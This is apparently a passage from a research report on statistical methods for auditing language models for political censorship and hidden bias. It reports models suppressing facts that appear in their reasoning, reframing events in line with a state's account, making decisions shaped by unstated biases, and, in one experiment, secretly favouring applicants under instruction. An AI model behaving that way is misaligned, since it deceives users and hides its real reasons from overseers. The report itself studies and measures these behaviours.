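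The same authors found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives an example. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people do not generally consider it one. Asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* acknowledges that none of the authors' studies alone proves the explanation, but argues that together they make a compelling case.

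### Written reasoning and final answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model evidently had it available. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to audit DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. As a control, they asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

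DeepSeek gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics: four requests produced an error message and eight an empty reply. For the rest, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100.

The score was zero for 72 topics, or about 11%, meaning that the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer used none of its words. Zero scores were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and there were none for technology or the environment.

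It did not happen for any of the 20 comparison topics either, but that is a small sample. If the true rate for those topics had also been 11%, there would still have been about a 9% chance of finding no cases. The relevance scores as a whole are better evidence, because they were significantly lower for the sensitive topics. But the comparison topics differed in more than sensitivity, since none was about China and their prompts did not mention the country.

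Qiu and colleagues then looked for what the answers had left out. They gave each piece of R1's reasoning to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. For topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in the expected answer but not the actual one in 52 cases, and "evidence" or "fact" did so in 58. In answers on broader issues, R1 used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more than expected, and the researchers note that these words are also common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

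This second comparison is weaker than the first because V3 is a different model and words things differently. The words most often missing included "review", "dimension", "objective" and "suggestion". People use such words to assess writing, so V3 may sometimes have commented on the reasoning it received instead of answering the original question. The researchers could have measured this effect by having V3 rewrite the reasoning on many more neutral topics.

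A gap between a model's reasoning and its answer is good evidence that the model could have mentioned something, but poor evidence that it should have, because both people and models try out ideas in notes and later drop some of them for good reasons. The method can also miss suppression if training has removed a subject from the reasoning too, because the reasoning and the answer will then agree. Qiu and colleagues raise this possibility for historical topics, where about a quarter of the prompts showed signs of censorship but the expected and actual answers were very similar.

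### Language, location and length

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, tested a much wider range of requests. They collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. For online models, they also varied the user's apparent location by connecting through 12 countries. They use "hard moderation" to mean a refusal and "soft moderation" to cover evasive or incomplete answers, long disclaimers, changes of subject and misinformation.

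The rate of soft moderation was 14.3% in German and 24.9% in Zulu. When outright refusals are included, the gap shrinks to 27.6% against 33.8%, because German had the highest refusal rate, at 13.3%. The researchers counted an answer with both kinds of moderation only as a refusal, so the soft moderation rate alone can make German answers seem fuller than they were.

The effect of location is harder to interpret. Users who appeared to be in Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But the GPT and Gemini models were unavailable there, so the Russian figure covers only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the difference in available models could produce a difference between countries even if no model responded differently by location. Comparing locations within one model avoids this problem.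 Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same set of statements about German politics more than 50% of the time from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil.

Moderated answers had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others. The researchers suggest that software might detect moderation from unusually short or fast replies. The moderated answers include refusals, which are naturally short, so the medians do not show how much a partial answer leaves out.

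The soft moderation rates also depend heavily on the grader. Lipphardt and colleagues trained their own classifier, which flagged 54% of answers, while Gemini and ChatGPT flagged about 16% and 17%. For example, only the new classifier flagged a reply to the statement that gay people are a burden on society. The model had disagreed and said that everybody deserves respect. The researchers count this as soft moderation because the model did not go along with the user's view, but the reply omits nothing that the user asked for. Political statements had an average moderation rate of 17%, far below the 53% for hate speech, so the overall rates are weak evidence of political omission.

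### From refusal to reframing

Short answers may be a poor warning sign for newer models. In their August 2026 audit of models that handle both images and text, Yang and colleagues collected 21,708 answers about politically sensitive pictures and subjects. They measured refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", in which an answer promotes the Chinese government's account, such as by calling the tanks near Tiananmen Square a "military parade" or a detention facility a vocational training centre.

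The table shows how four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen behaved.

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length of answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

A developer who tracked only refusals would conclude that the models had become more open. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, and the latest has a different design. Longer answers also have more room for at least one sentence that promotes the official account, so length may explain some of the rise. The researchers treat the pattern as descriptive because four versions are too few to test reliably for a trend.

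When a model reframes an event, it usually leaves out what happened and puts something else in its place. About 85% of all answers failed to convey all the expected facts correctly, mostly by leaving facts out without replacing them, so omission alone was too common to be a useful signal here. Among the answers that failed, 57% of those with state-aligned framing contained invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the others.

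The framing was much more common in answers about sensitive subjects. Chinese models used it in 18.4% of answers about highly sensitive pictures and 3.5% of those about less sensitive ones, while the two non-Chinese models used it in 5.9% and 0.4%. Every model also used it more often in Chinese than in English, with overall rates of 16.0% and 5.9%.

A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers. Language models used as graders did better but still missed more than half of the reframed answers that most human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. The experts often disagreed about what counts as promoting an official account.

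### Criticism of restrictive governments

The Associated Press report is based on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten models, including one of Meta's. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, and Meta funds it, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, it picked four targets, such as a named leader, a public office or the government as a whole. It sent every model seven requests about each target, five times each, in English and from an Australian internet address. Excluding technical failures, this gave 13,524 answers.

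Two of the seven requests asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a permissive country and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The Board counted a limerick as a refusal if it contained no criticism, so the figures include some soft censorship. The Board's automatic labels agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

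Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Refusal rates for these requests did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. But when models answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the protester. They were also more likely to say that users should support the governments of permissive countries, so their answers did not consistently favor restrictive governments.

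Concern for safety could also explain some refusals to write a flyer, since handing one out is riskier in Bangkok than in London, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse a limerick to somebody in Australia. The countries also differ in many ways besides their speech laws, including how much English text exists about their leaders. Although each of the two figures is based on up to 2,000 requests, any conclusion about restrictive countries in general depends on only ten places, which the Board did not choose at random.

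### Evidence of intent

None of these comparisons can establish that somebody decided to censor a subject. Error messages and canned replies come closest, because somebody must have set up the filter or written the text. But the filter may have a broader purpose. For example, Gemini's refusals to discuss politicians came largely from general safety filters that the researchers had left at their default setting.

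Regulation makes deliberate omission more plausible for Chinese models. Noels and colleagues point out that Chinese rules require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". A developer who must follow such a rule has a reason to restrict political answers, but a particular omission may still have another cause. Western developers need not follow these rules for models they do not offer in China, yet their models show some of the same patterns. Training on censored text could produce these patterns without the developer knowing. According to ABC News, the *Nature* study found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

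Asking the model for its reasons does not help much. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models declined to criticise Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, however confident they sound.

Auditors can narrow down the cause of an omission when a model is available both as a download and through the developer's own service. If the omission appears only in the service, it probably comes from a filter or hidden instructions there. Lipphardt and colleagues compared the two versions of DeepSeek and report soft moderation rates of 26.8% online and 23.2% for the download, although their abstract reverses the difference. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1 also censored answers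 when run outside the company's service. A filter on the service therefore cannot be the only cause, but the model could have learned this behaviour from either censored training text or deliberate tuning.

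## Searching for a bias nobody has specified

Every comparison so far counted something chosen in advance, such as a fact, a refusal or a loan approval. But nobody can list everything a model might mention more often for one group than another, and an auditor who never thinks of volunteering won't count how often the model mentions it. To look for biases they haven't specified, auditors can compare whole answers, try to guess the group from the answer, look for the words or descriptions that differ most, or have a language model propose hypotheses.

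### Comparing whole answers

The broadest approach tests whether the answers differ at all. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) call their version distribution-based perturbation analysis. It has five steps for one matched pair of prompts.

1. The auditor collects the same number of answers to each prompt, say 20 about group A and 20 about group B.
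2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The auditor calculates how similar the lists are for each pair of answers. There are 190 pairs within the answers about A, and 400 pairs that combine an answer about A with one about B.
4. The auditor measures how far the distribution of the 190 similarities differs from that of the 400. If the group makes no difference, an answer about A should resemble the answers about B as closely as it resembles the other answers about A.
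5. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the 40 answers, repeats step 4, and does this many times.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

In step 4, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. Each answer about A contributes to 19 of the 190 similarities, so the similarities are not independent, and the shuffle has to move whole answers rather than individual similarities. Shuffling requires no new answers from the model, so the test takes little extra computation.

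The researchers tested the method by adding role instructions to a medical question. "Act as a doctor" should hardly change the answer, while "Act as a comedian" should. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but two of the four unrelated roles did. The divergence was 0.32 for the comedian but still 0.22 for the doctor. Small samples evidently produce a sizeable divergence by chance, so the divergence means little until the auditor compares it with the shuffled results.

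The outcome depends heavily on the embedding model. For GPT-3.5, three of the eight roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but all eight did with each of three other embedding models. The divergence measure also matters. In another comparison, two roles had a significant effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and all eight did with energy distance. These counts seem to contradict Rauba and colleagues' description of the significance results as fairly consistent across measures. An auditor should therefore choose both the embedding model and the divergence measure before looking at the results.

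The test cannot detect a difference that the embedding does not capture. Suppose the answers about groups A and B are 300-word profiles that differ only in how often they include one clause about volunteering. If a profile has nearly the same embedding with and without the clause, the similarities will hardly change, and the test will detect the gap little more often than it raises a false alarm. The researchers point out that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure.

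The test can also detect differences that don't matter. Answers about group A contain group A's name, which may be enough to distinguish them from answers about group B. The auditor should therefore replace both names with "the group" before computing the embeddings. Even then, a significant result does not identify what differs.

### Predicting the group from the answer

If a classifier can guess the group more often than chance allows from answers it was not trained on, the answers must differ between groups. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) used this idea to audit models acting as librarians. Earlier experiments had found that human librarians sometimes gave less complete and less courteous replies to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names.

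The researchers wrote emails that asked typical questions, such as how to upload a CV or recover a password, and signed them with invented names. The names represented two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups in equal numbers. Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B each answered 2,500 emails as a university librarian and 2,500 as a public librarian, in five runs of 500 for each role.

For each model and setting, the researchers recorded how prominently each answer used the 50 most frequent content words. They removed titles such as "Ms.", which would have revealed the sender's sex. They then trained three kinds of classifier on four of the five runs and tested how well they predicted the sender's group in the remaining run, repeating this until each run had served once as the test.

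The classifiers beat chance significantly only when predicting sex from Llama's answers as a university librarian. Two of the three did so, with accuracies of 53.6% and 55.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers then fitted a regression to find the words responsible. They required a p-value below 0.001 and a large effect, and only "dear" met both conditions. Llama opened with "Dear" and the person's name in 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men.

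Wang and colleagues considered this difference mild because it concerned a greeting and appeared in one model and one setting. The classifiers' accuracy does not measure how serious a difference is. They might have been equally accurate if Llama had recommended fewer databases to women, which would have been a much more serious finding. The statistics identify the word, but someone who knows the service has to judge whether it matters. An earlier audit, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), also had classifiers predict the type of patron. Differences between patron types could well be appropriate, since a professor and a visitor may have access to different collections.

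A classifier's accuracy can be close to 50% even when the two groups differ substantially. For a single yes-or-no feature and two groups of equal size, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the groups' rates. The gap of nearly 18 points in the use of "Dear" allows at most 58.9%, and the 15-point gap in mentions of volunteering gives the 57.5% calculated earlier. A classifier that is right 53% of the time may therefore have found a feature with a gap of 6 points.

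The audit's significance test was also weak. It compared the average of only five accuracies with chance, and after correction for nine tests, that average had to be about 5.4 standard errors from chance to count as significant. None of the 18 tests for race or ethnicity reached this threshold. But in the largest case, a classifier guessed the group correctly for about 494 of Ministral's 2,500 answers as a public librarian, compared with 417 expected by chance. If the guesses are roughly independent, this is more than four standard errors above chance. An auditor could check whether chance explains the result by shuffling the group labels, retraining the classifier each time and counting how often it does as well.

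The names may also have been poor signals of race, which would weaken the finding of no racial difference. The researchers chose first names by sex alone and drew surnames in proportion to how common they are in each racial group, so a sender labelled Black could easily have a surname that most readers associate with white people.

Finally, a classifier can use only the features it receives. If "volunteer" is not among the 50 most frequent words, this method will miss the gap between groups A and B. For this reason, Wang and colleagues describe their audit as a first screen. The audit compares vocabulary, and two answers with the same vocabulary may differ in accuracy or usefulness.

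### Finding the words and descriptions that differ

After a general test finds a difference, the auditor still has to identify it. Ranking words by the difference in their counts between groups puts common words such as "the" at the top, because their counts vary most. Ranking them by the ratio of those counts favours rare words, such as one that happens to appear three times for one group and never for the other.

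Weighted log-odds avoid both problems. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn introduced the method in 2008 to compare the language of Democrats and Republicans. It first adds a small number of imaginary occurrences to each word's count, based on how common the word is overall, so that rare words no longer produce extreme ratios. Let y be a word's count for a group, n the group's total number of words, a the imaginary count for that word and a₀ the imaginary count for all words. The difference in log-odds is

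δ = log[(y_A + a) / (n_A + a₀ − y_A − a)] − log[(y_B + a) / (n_B + a₀ − y_B − a)],

and the score divides it by its approximate standard error:

z = δ / √(1/(y_A + a) + 1/(y_B + a)).

Suppose an auditor has 400 answers of 150 words about each group, and adds 1,000 imaginary words in the same proportions as the real ones. The table shows three invented words.

| Word | Count for A | Count for B | Difference | Ratio | z |
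|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3,600 | 3,540 | 60 | 1.02 | 0.7 |
| volunteering | 240 | 180 | 60 | 1.33 | 2.9 |
| regatta | 3 | 0 | 3 | infinite | 0.8 |

"Volunteering" now stands out from the other two. But a z of 2.9 would not be convincing if the auditor had compared 5,000 words, because the Bonferroni threshold would be about 4.4. The formula also treats every word as an independent observation, although words in the same answer are related. The ranking is best used to suggest features that the auditor can then count answer by answer.

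Comparing individual words can also split a single factual difference between answers among several words, since one answer may mention volunteering, another the food bank and a third "giving up their weekends". More recent methods therefore have a language model describe the difference. In a 2022 method by Zhong and colleagues, a model reads a sample from each of two sets of texts and proposes descriptions that might be true more often of one set, such as "mentions unpaid work for the community". A second model checks each description against more texts, and the method ranks the descriptions by how much more often they are true of one set than of the other.

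Showing a model both sets of answers lets it detect an omission, because it can notice that the answers about A include unrequested information that the other set lacks.

The sample still has to show the pattern. If the model reads 20 answers about each group, then in about one sample in five the fact will appear no more often for A than for B, even though the true gap is 15 points. Repeating the process with different samples reduces this risk. The auditor should also hide the groups' names, or the model may propose differences based on stereotypes. The checking model's errors can shrink or create a gap, as any grader's can.

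### Automated hypotheses

Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion on loan decisions, described at the start, through an automated search for what they call unverbalised biases. These are attributes that change a model's decisions without being cited as a factor in its written reasoning.

The search began with the applications rather than the answers. For each task, a program sorted the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and selected three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 applications and listed attributes that might influence a biased decision-maker. For each attribute, it also wrote an instruction for making the attribute more prominent, another for removing or reversing it, and a guide to recognising it in a model's reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini followed the instructions to write two versions of each application, for example one in formal language and one in casual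 language.

GPT-5.2 then checked up to 100 pairs for each attribute to see whether anything else had changed. The researchers kept an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs were acceptable, which eliminated 235 of 556 attributes. They also dropped any attribute that the tested model gave as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers. Later they applied the same limit to the answers in which the decision had flipped between versions. Repeating a detail from the application did not count as giving a reason.

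The remaining attributes went through a series of tests, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. At every stage the researchers applied McNemar's test to the flipped decisions. Testing repeatedly gives chance several opportunities to produce a significant result, so they used a rule that demands much stronger evidence early on:

required z at a given stage = required z at the end / √(share of the applications used so far).

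If the final test requires a z of 3.3, a test after a quarter of the applications requires 6.6. The researchers also abandoned an attribute when its simulated chance of ever becoming significant was below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole search cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias.

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of them had each unverbalised bias.

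| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic minorities | Other biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews for a software job | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish fluency (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The search reported 52 biases, although many were variants of one another. Six attributes in the hiring task were about gender; some changed the first name and others the pronouns. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Karvonen and Marks had already found the preferences for women and Black candidates by hand, using the same CVs, so finding them again is some evidence that the search works. The preferences for Spanish fluency, good English and formal language were new.

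In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the loan when the applicant was "Caucasian", citing possible fraud and an implausible income for a janitor, but approved it when he was "African American", describing the same income as strong. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 percentage points more often and rarely gave ethnicity as a reason.

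Every gender bias in the results favoured women and every ethnic bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected an older bias, but they have no direct evidence for this.

### How reliable the automated search is

In five runs on the smaller Gemma model, the loan search found a gender bias every time, biases for good English and formal tone four times, and an ethnic bias twice. No run contradicted another, but a single run can easily miss a bias.

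The researchers also planted biases in the larger Gemma model by instructing it to secretly favour certain applicants. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. It detected the other six but discarded them because the filter wrongly concluded that the model had given the attribute as a reason. This is a good result for strong biases, but the test provides little evidence about effects of 3 points, because the instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other.

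Because the search filters out attributes that a model states as reasons, a biased model can still produce a short list of findings. In admissions, the search reported nothing for Grok because the first filter had removed 69 of 79 attributes. Grok often discussed applicants' backgrounds openly, with remarks such as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". When the researchers tested the effect of good English on hiring, one model accepted candidates who had it 21.5 percentage points more often. The search did not report this effect because 79% of the responses gave language as a reason.

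Flaws in the generated versions are a more serious problem, and GPT-5.2 caught many of them. Pairs meant to vary the prestige of a candidate's university often replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of qualification. Pairs meant to vary the length of a CV also differed in the achievements they listed.

Other pairs that differed in more than the intended trait were not caught. In the researchers' example of a preference for formal language, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants one that allows "my family and me to recharge". Gemma may have responded to the mention of family as well as the tone. A human rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale, and 80% of those ratings were within one point of GPT-5.2's, so GPT-5.2 could still have missed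 many such differences.

The preference for Spanish raises a similar question, because a second language is a real skill. The researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models, using 200 pairs for each language. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had almost no effect. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests the models were responding to an association with ethnicity and not only to a skill. But none of these effects passed the full series of tests, and QwQ-32B, the model with the original bias, was not among the four.

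The wording of the versions adds uncertainty that the p-values do not include. In three trials, the researchers generated new versions for nine attributes and tested them on the smaller Gemma model. The direction of each effect stayed the same, but one effect of gender was 2.0 points in two of the trials and 0.2 points in the third. For the four attributes that the search had flagged as biases, the standard deviation between trials averaged 0.75 points, compared with an average effect of 1.6 points.

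Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, but such thresholds also tend to exaggerate the size of the findings that remain, as low statistical power does. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong has the same tendency. Only 35 of the 52 intervals they report exclude zero, but the intervals are probably too wide because the researchers calculated them with a formula for unrelated samples, which ignores the precision gained from matched pairs.

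### Associations in open-ended stories

Unlike a loan decision, a story has no single yes-or-no outcome to compare. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 characteristics, such as being a homeowner, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. This produced 2,844 stories per model and language.

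The researchers prompted models to write stories that revealed the character's background, and the models chose the details. Three other models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, such as age, religion and income, choosing each value from a fixed list. The researchers could find associations without guessing in advance which characteristics would go together, but only between items on their lists.

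They first tested whether a specified attribute, such as religion, affected another, such as profession. They then looked for the particular combinations responsible, using a correction for multiple tests that remains valid however the tests are related. To measure the strength of a combination they used its lift:

lift = P(second characteristic | first characteristic specified) / P(second characteristic overall).

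The study reported a combination only if it was significant and its lift was at least 2. This threshold excludes weak associations, but also some that matter. For example, the mention rates of 60% and 45% give a lift of only 0.60/0.525 = 1.14 for group A. A characteristic shared by more than half of all characters cannot reach a lift of 2, because no conditional probability can exceed 100%.

The analysis found 1,580 different associations. Many were harmless, such as that between being over 65 and being retired. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median answer was at least "agree". Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 models made non-binary characters disproportionately likely to work in the arts, and 12 made Jewish characters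 disproportionately likely to work in finance. Few readers would object to one story about a Jewish banker, so a check on single stories would probably miss this pattern.

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture that a language evokes. Low statistical power may explain part of the pattern, because each characteristic had only 36 stories per model in each language. If the test had a 20% chance of detecting an association in any one language, an association equally strong in all ten would turn up in only two on average.

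The labels and ratings have limits too. The researchers checked the recorded attributes by hand for 30 stories, all in English or French, and found that 4.8% of the attributes contradicted the human reading. Errors may be more common in the other eight languages. The harm raters all lived in one country and about 90% were white, so they may not have recognised stereotypes familiar elsewhere. Requesting details about background in the prompt probably also produced more associations than an ordinary request for a story would.

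An association may also come from something other than the attribute it is labelled with. In English, harmful associations with Christian characters were relatively common, although Christians are the largest religious group in most English-speaking countries. The researchers think the models often portrayed these characters as working-class Latin Americans. Their method detects the association with religion but cannot separate the effect of religion from that of ethnicity or class.

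### Discovery and confirmation

A search that examines enough features will find a large difference even when the model treats both groups alike. Suppose an auditor has 400 answers about each group and compares how often they mention each of 1,000 unrelated facts. If every fact has a 50% chance of appearing in an answer about either group, the largest gap will typically be about 12 percentage points by chance alone. An ordinary test of that fact on the same answers will give a p-value below 0.001, which is misleading because the auditor chose the fact for its large gap in those answers.

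Bonferroni's correction would solve the problem if the auditor knew how many features the search covered. But when a person or a model reads 40 answers and remarks that group A's seem to mention volunteering more often, nobody knows how many other patterns would have prompted a similar remark, so the auditor can't calculate the correction.

Collecting new data solves the problem without requiring that number. The auditor searches one set of answers freely, then writes down the feature, the expected direction, the grading instructions and the test. The auditor then collects a second set and runs the test once. If the 12-point gap arose by chance, the probability of a significant result in the new answers is only 5%. If the gap is real, the new answers also give a fair estimate of its size, because they weren't used to select it.

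The second set should come from new prompts, because the search may have picked up a peculiarity of a few of the old ones. New answers to the old prompts would confirm only that the gap exists on those prompts. For the same reason, an auditor who splits an existing collection in two should keep all the answers to a prompt in the same half.

An auditor can collect new data more easily from a language model than from human subjects, and the confirmation sample need not be large. If the auditor tests ten candidate features and corrects for the ten tests, 400 new answers about each group give about a 93% chance of confirming a feature that truly appears in 60% of answers about one group and 45% of answers about the other.

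A single round of testing with a strict correction can discard leads that a second round could check. In an additional experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 attributes on a small Gemma model. The model approved loans for women 2.2 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 0.003, but the correction required a value below 0.0002. An auditor who treated this result as a lead could test it alone on new applications, where the usual threshold of 0.05 would apply.

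How strictly an auditor must separate the two sets depends on where the hypothesis came from. In the main search by Arcuschin and colleagues, some loan tests used all 2,500 applications, apparently including the 30 that o3 had read. This probably did little harm, because o3 had not seen any decisions and so could not have chosen attributes to fit chance patterns in them. Overlap is much riskier when the hypotheses come directly from the answers, as they do with weighted log-odds or plain-language descriptions.

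*StereoTales* used the same stories to find associations and to test their significance. The lists of attributes were fixed, so it was possible to correct properly for the number of tests, and an association that recurs in 23 separately trained models is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper probably overestimates the strength of the associations somewhat, because the researchers selected those with a large lift and did not measure them again in new stories.

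Repeating a test on new data does not fix a flawed comparison. If the formal versions of loan applications mention a family more often than the casual versions do, a second set written by the same model will probably have the same flaw, and the test will confirm an effect that may have nothing to do with formality. Before confirming a finding, the auditor should therefore read some of the pairs and rewrite those that differ in more than the intended attribute.

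## Bias confined to a small share of conversations

The sample sizes so far apply when the gap between groups A and B is the same in every conversation. A model may instead treat the groups alike in most conversations and differently in a few, such as those in one language or on one subject. Suppose the model mentions volunteering in 60% of answers about each group, except that in 5% of conversations the rate for group B is 45%. The overall rate for group B is then 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 45% = 59.25%, and the average gap is only 0.75 percentage points.

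By the usual power calculation, an overall test now needs about 67,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, because cutting the gap to a twentieth multiplies the required sample by nearly 400. With 400 answers per group, the test has about a 5.5% chance of detecting the gap, barely above the 5% rate at which it would report a gap if none existed.

An auditor who knows which 5% of conversations to examine still needs only 173 answers per group from them. If the auditor can't request them directly but can recognise them afterwards, about 3,460 random conversations per group will include the 173 needed.

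| Share of conversations with the 15-point gap | Average gap, in points | Answers per group, overall test | Answers per group, random sample tested only in the affected share | Answers per group, all from the affected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| 20% | 3 | 4,230 | 865 | 173 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 67,000 | 3,460 | 173 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 1.7 million | 17,300 | 173 |

Choosing which conversations to examine therefore matters more than collecting many answers. More answers also can't correct for a grader whose errors differ between the groups. If those errors lower group B's mention rate by one percentage point more than group A's, they create a false gap larger than the real one.

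### Testing within topics, languages and types of user

In stratified testing, the auditor divides the conversations into strata, for example by topic, language or type of user, and compares the groups within each stratum. Suppose there are 20 topics, each with 5% of the conversations, and the gap exists in only one. The auditor doesn't know which, so the Bonferroni correction must cover 20 tests. With the correction, the auditor needs about 330 answers per group in each topic instead of 173, or 6,600 per group in all. That is a tenth of what the overall test requires, and the auditor also learns which topic has the gap.

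The saving disappears if the auditor divides the conversations too finely. Crossing 20 topics with ten languages and five types of user gives 1,000 strata. The stricter correction raises the requirement only to about 530 answers per stratum, but the 1,000 strata together need about 530,000 answers per group. Dividing by the wrong characteristic doesn't help either. If the bias depends on language and every topic has the same mix of languages, each topic will show the same gap of 0.75 points.

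Auditors who use an existing dataset often can't add items to a small stratum, as they could if they wrote their own prompts. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compared a content-moderation system's errors across languages. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language was unclear and 4 of 46 harmless items in English. The two rates differed by 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the rate on the 12 unclear items ran from 5% to 45%.

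Corrections for multiple testing can follow the structure of the strata. Abeliuk and colleagues, who analysed nine kinds of task separately, recommend hierarchical control of the false discovery rate for future audits. In a typical version, the auditor first tests each topic as a whole, then tests the languages within it only if the topic shows a significant bias. This requires fewer tests but may miss a bias in one language if data from the other languages dilute it.

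### Searching many subgroups

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between flagging groups that a model treats differently and certifying that it treats groups alike. To flag groups, they set a tolerable difference in advance and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false flags. They certify a model as fair if the confidence interval for its differences includes zero. A model passes this rule too easily when groups are small, because their intervals are wide. An equivalence test would avoid this problem.

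A search that controls false alarms may have little power to detect real differences. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for kinds of question on which Claude Haiku 4.5 made more errors. They compared the real differences in error rates with those from shuffled labels, then checked the ones that stood out on separate questions. The search confirmed six patterns in a test they had built and none in two public benchmarks. But each audit had only 115 to 160 questions. In simulations of that size, the procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and reached 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. The benchmarks could therefore still contain gaps as large as the one between groups A and B.

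Searches over combinations of traits can also raise false alarms when separate effects add together. Suppose a model mentions volunteering 10 percentage points less often for group B than for group A and, separately, 5 points less often when the user is young. Young users who ask about group B will then see volunteering mentioned 15 points less often than older users who ask about group A. The two separate effects account for the whole gap, so it is not evidence of a further bias specific to that combination.

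Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often audits make this mistake. A common criterion flags a combination of traits when its results are further from the average than those of either trait alone. The researchers built 150 datasets in which traits had separate effects but never interacted, each with 738 combinations to test. The common criterion flagged 66.1 combinations per dataset, all of them false. Their own test, which compares each combination with the sum of its traits' separate effects, flagged 0.09 per dataset. But when answers were limited to the steps of a questionnaire scale, the new test raised a false flag in about 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%.

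The researchers then had 13 open models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, the common criterion flagged 7.1% of combinations and the new test flagged 3.0%. The broad search also had too little data to detect an interaction between caste and class, which appeared in 12 of the 13 models when the researchers changed only those traits in a description. Models may still treat people worse for a combination that the new test does not flag, because two ordinary biases can add up to a large one.

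### Secret loyalties

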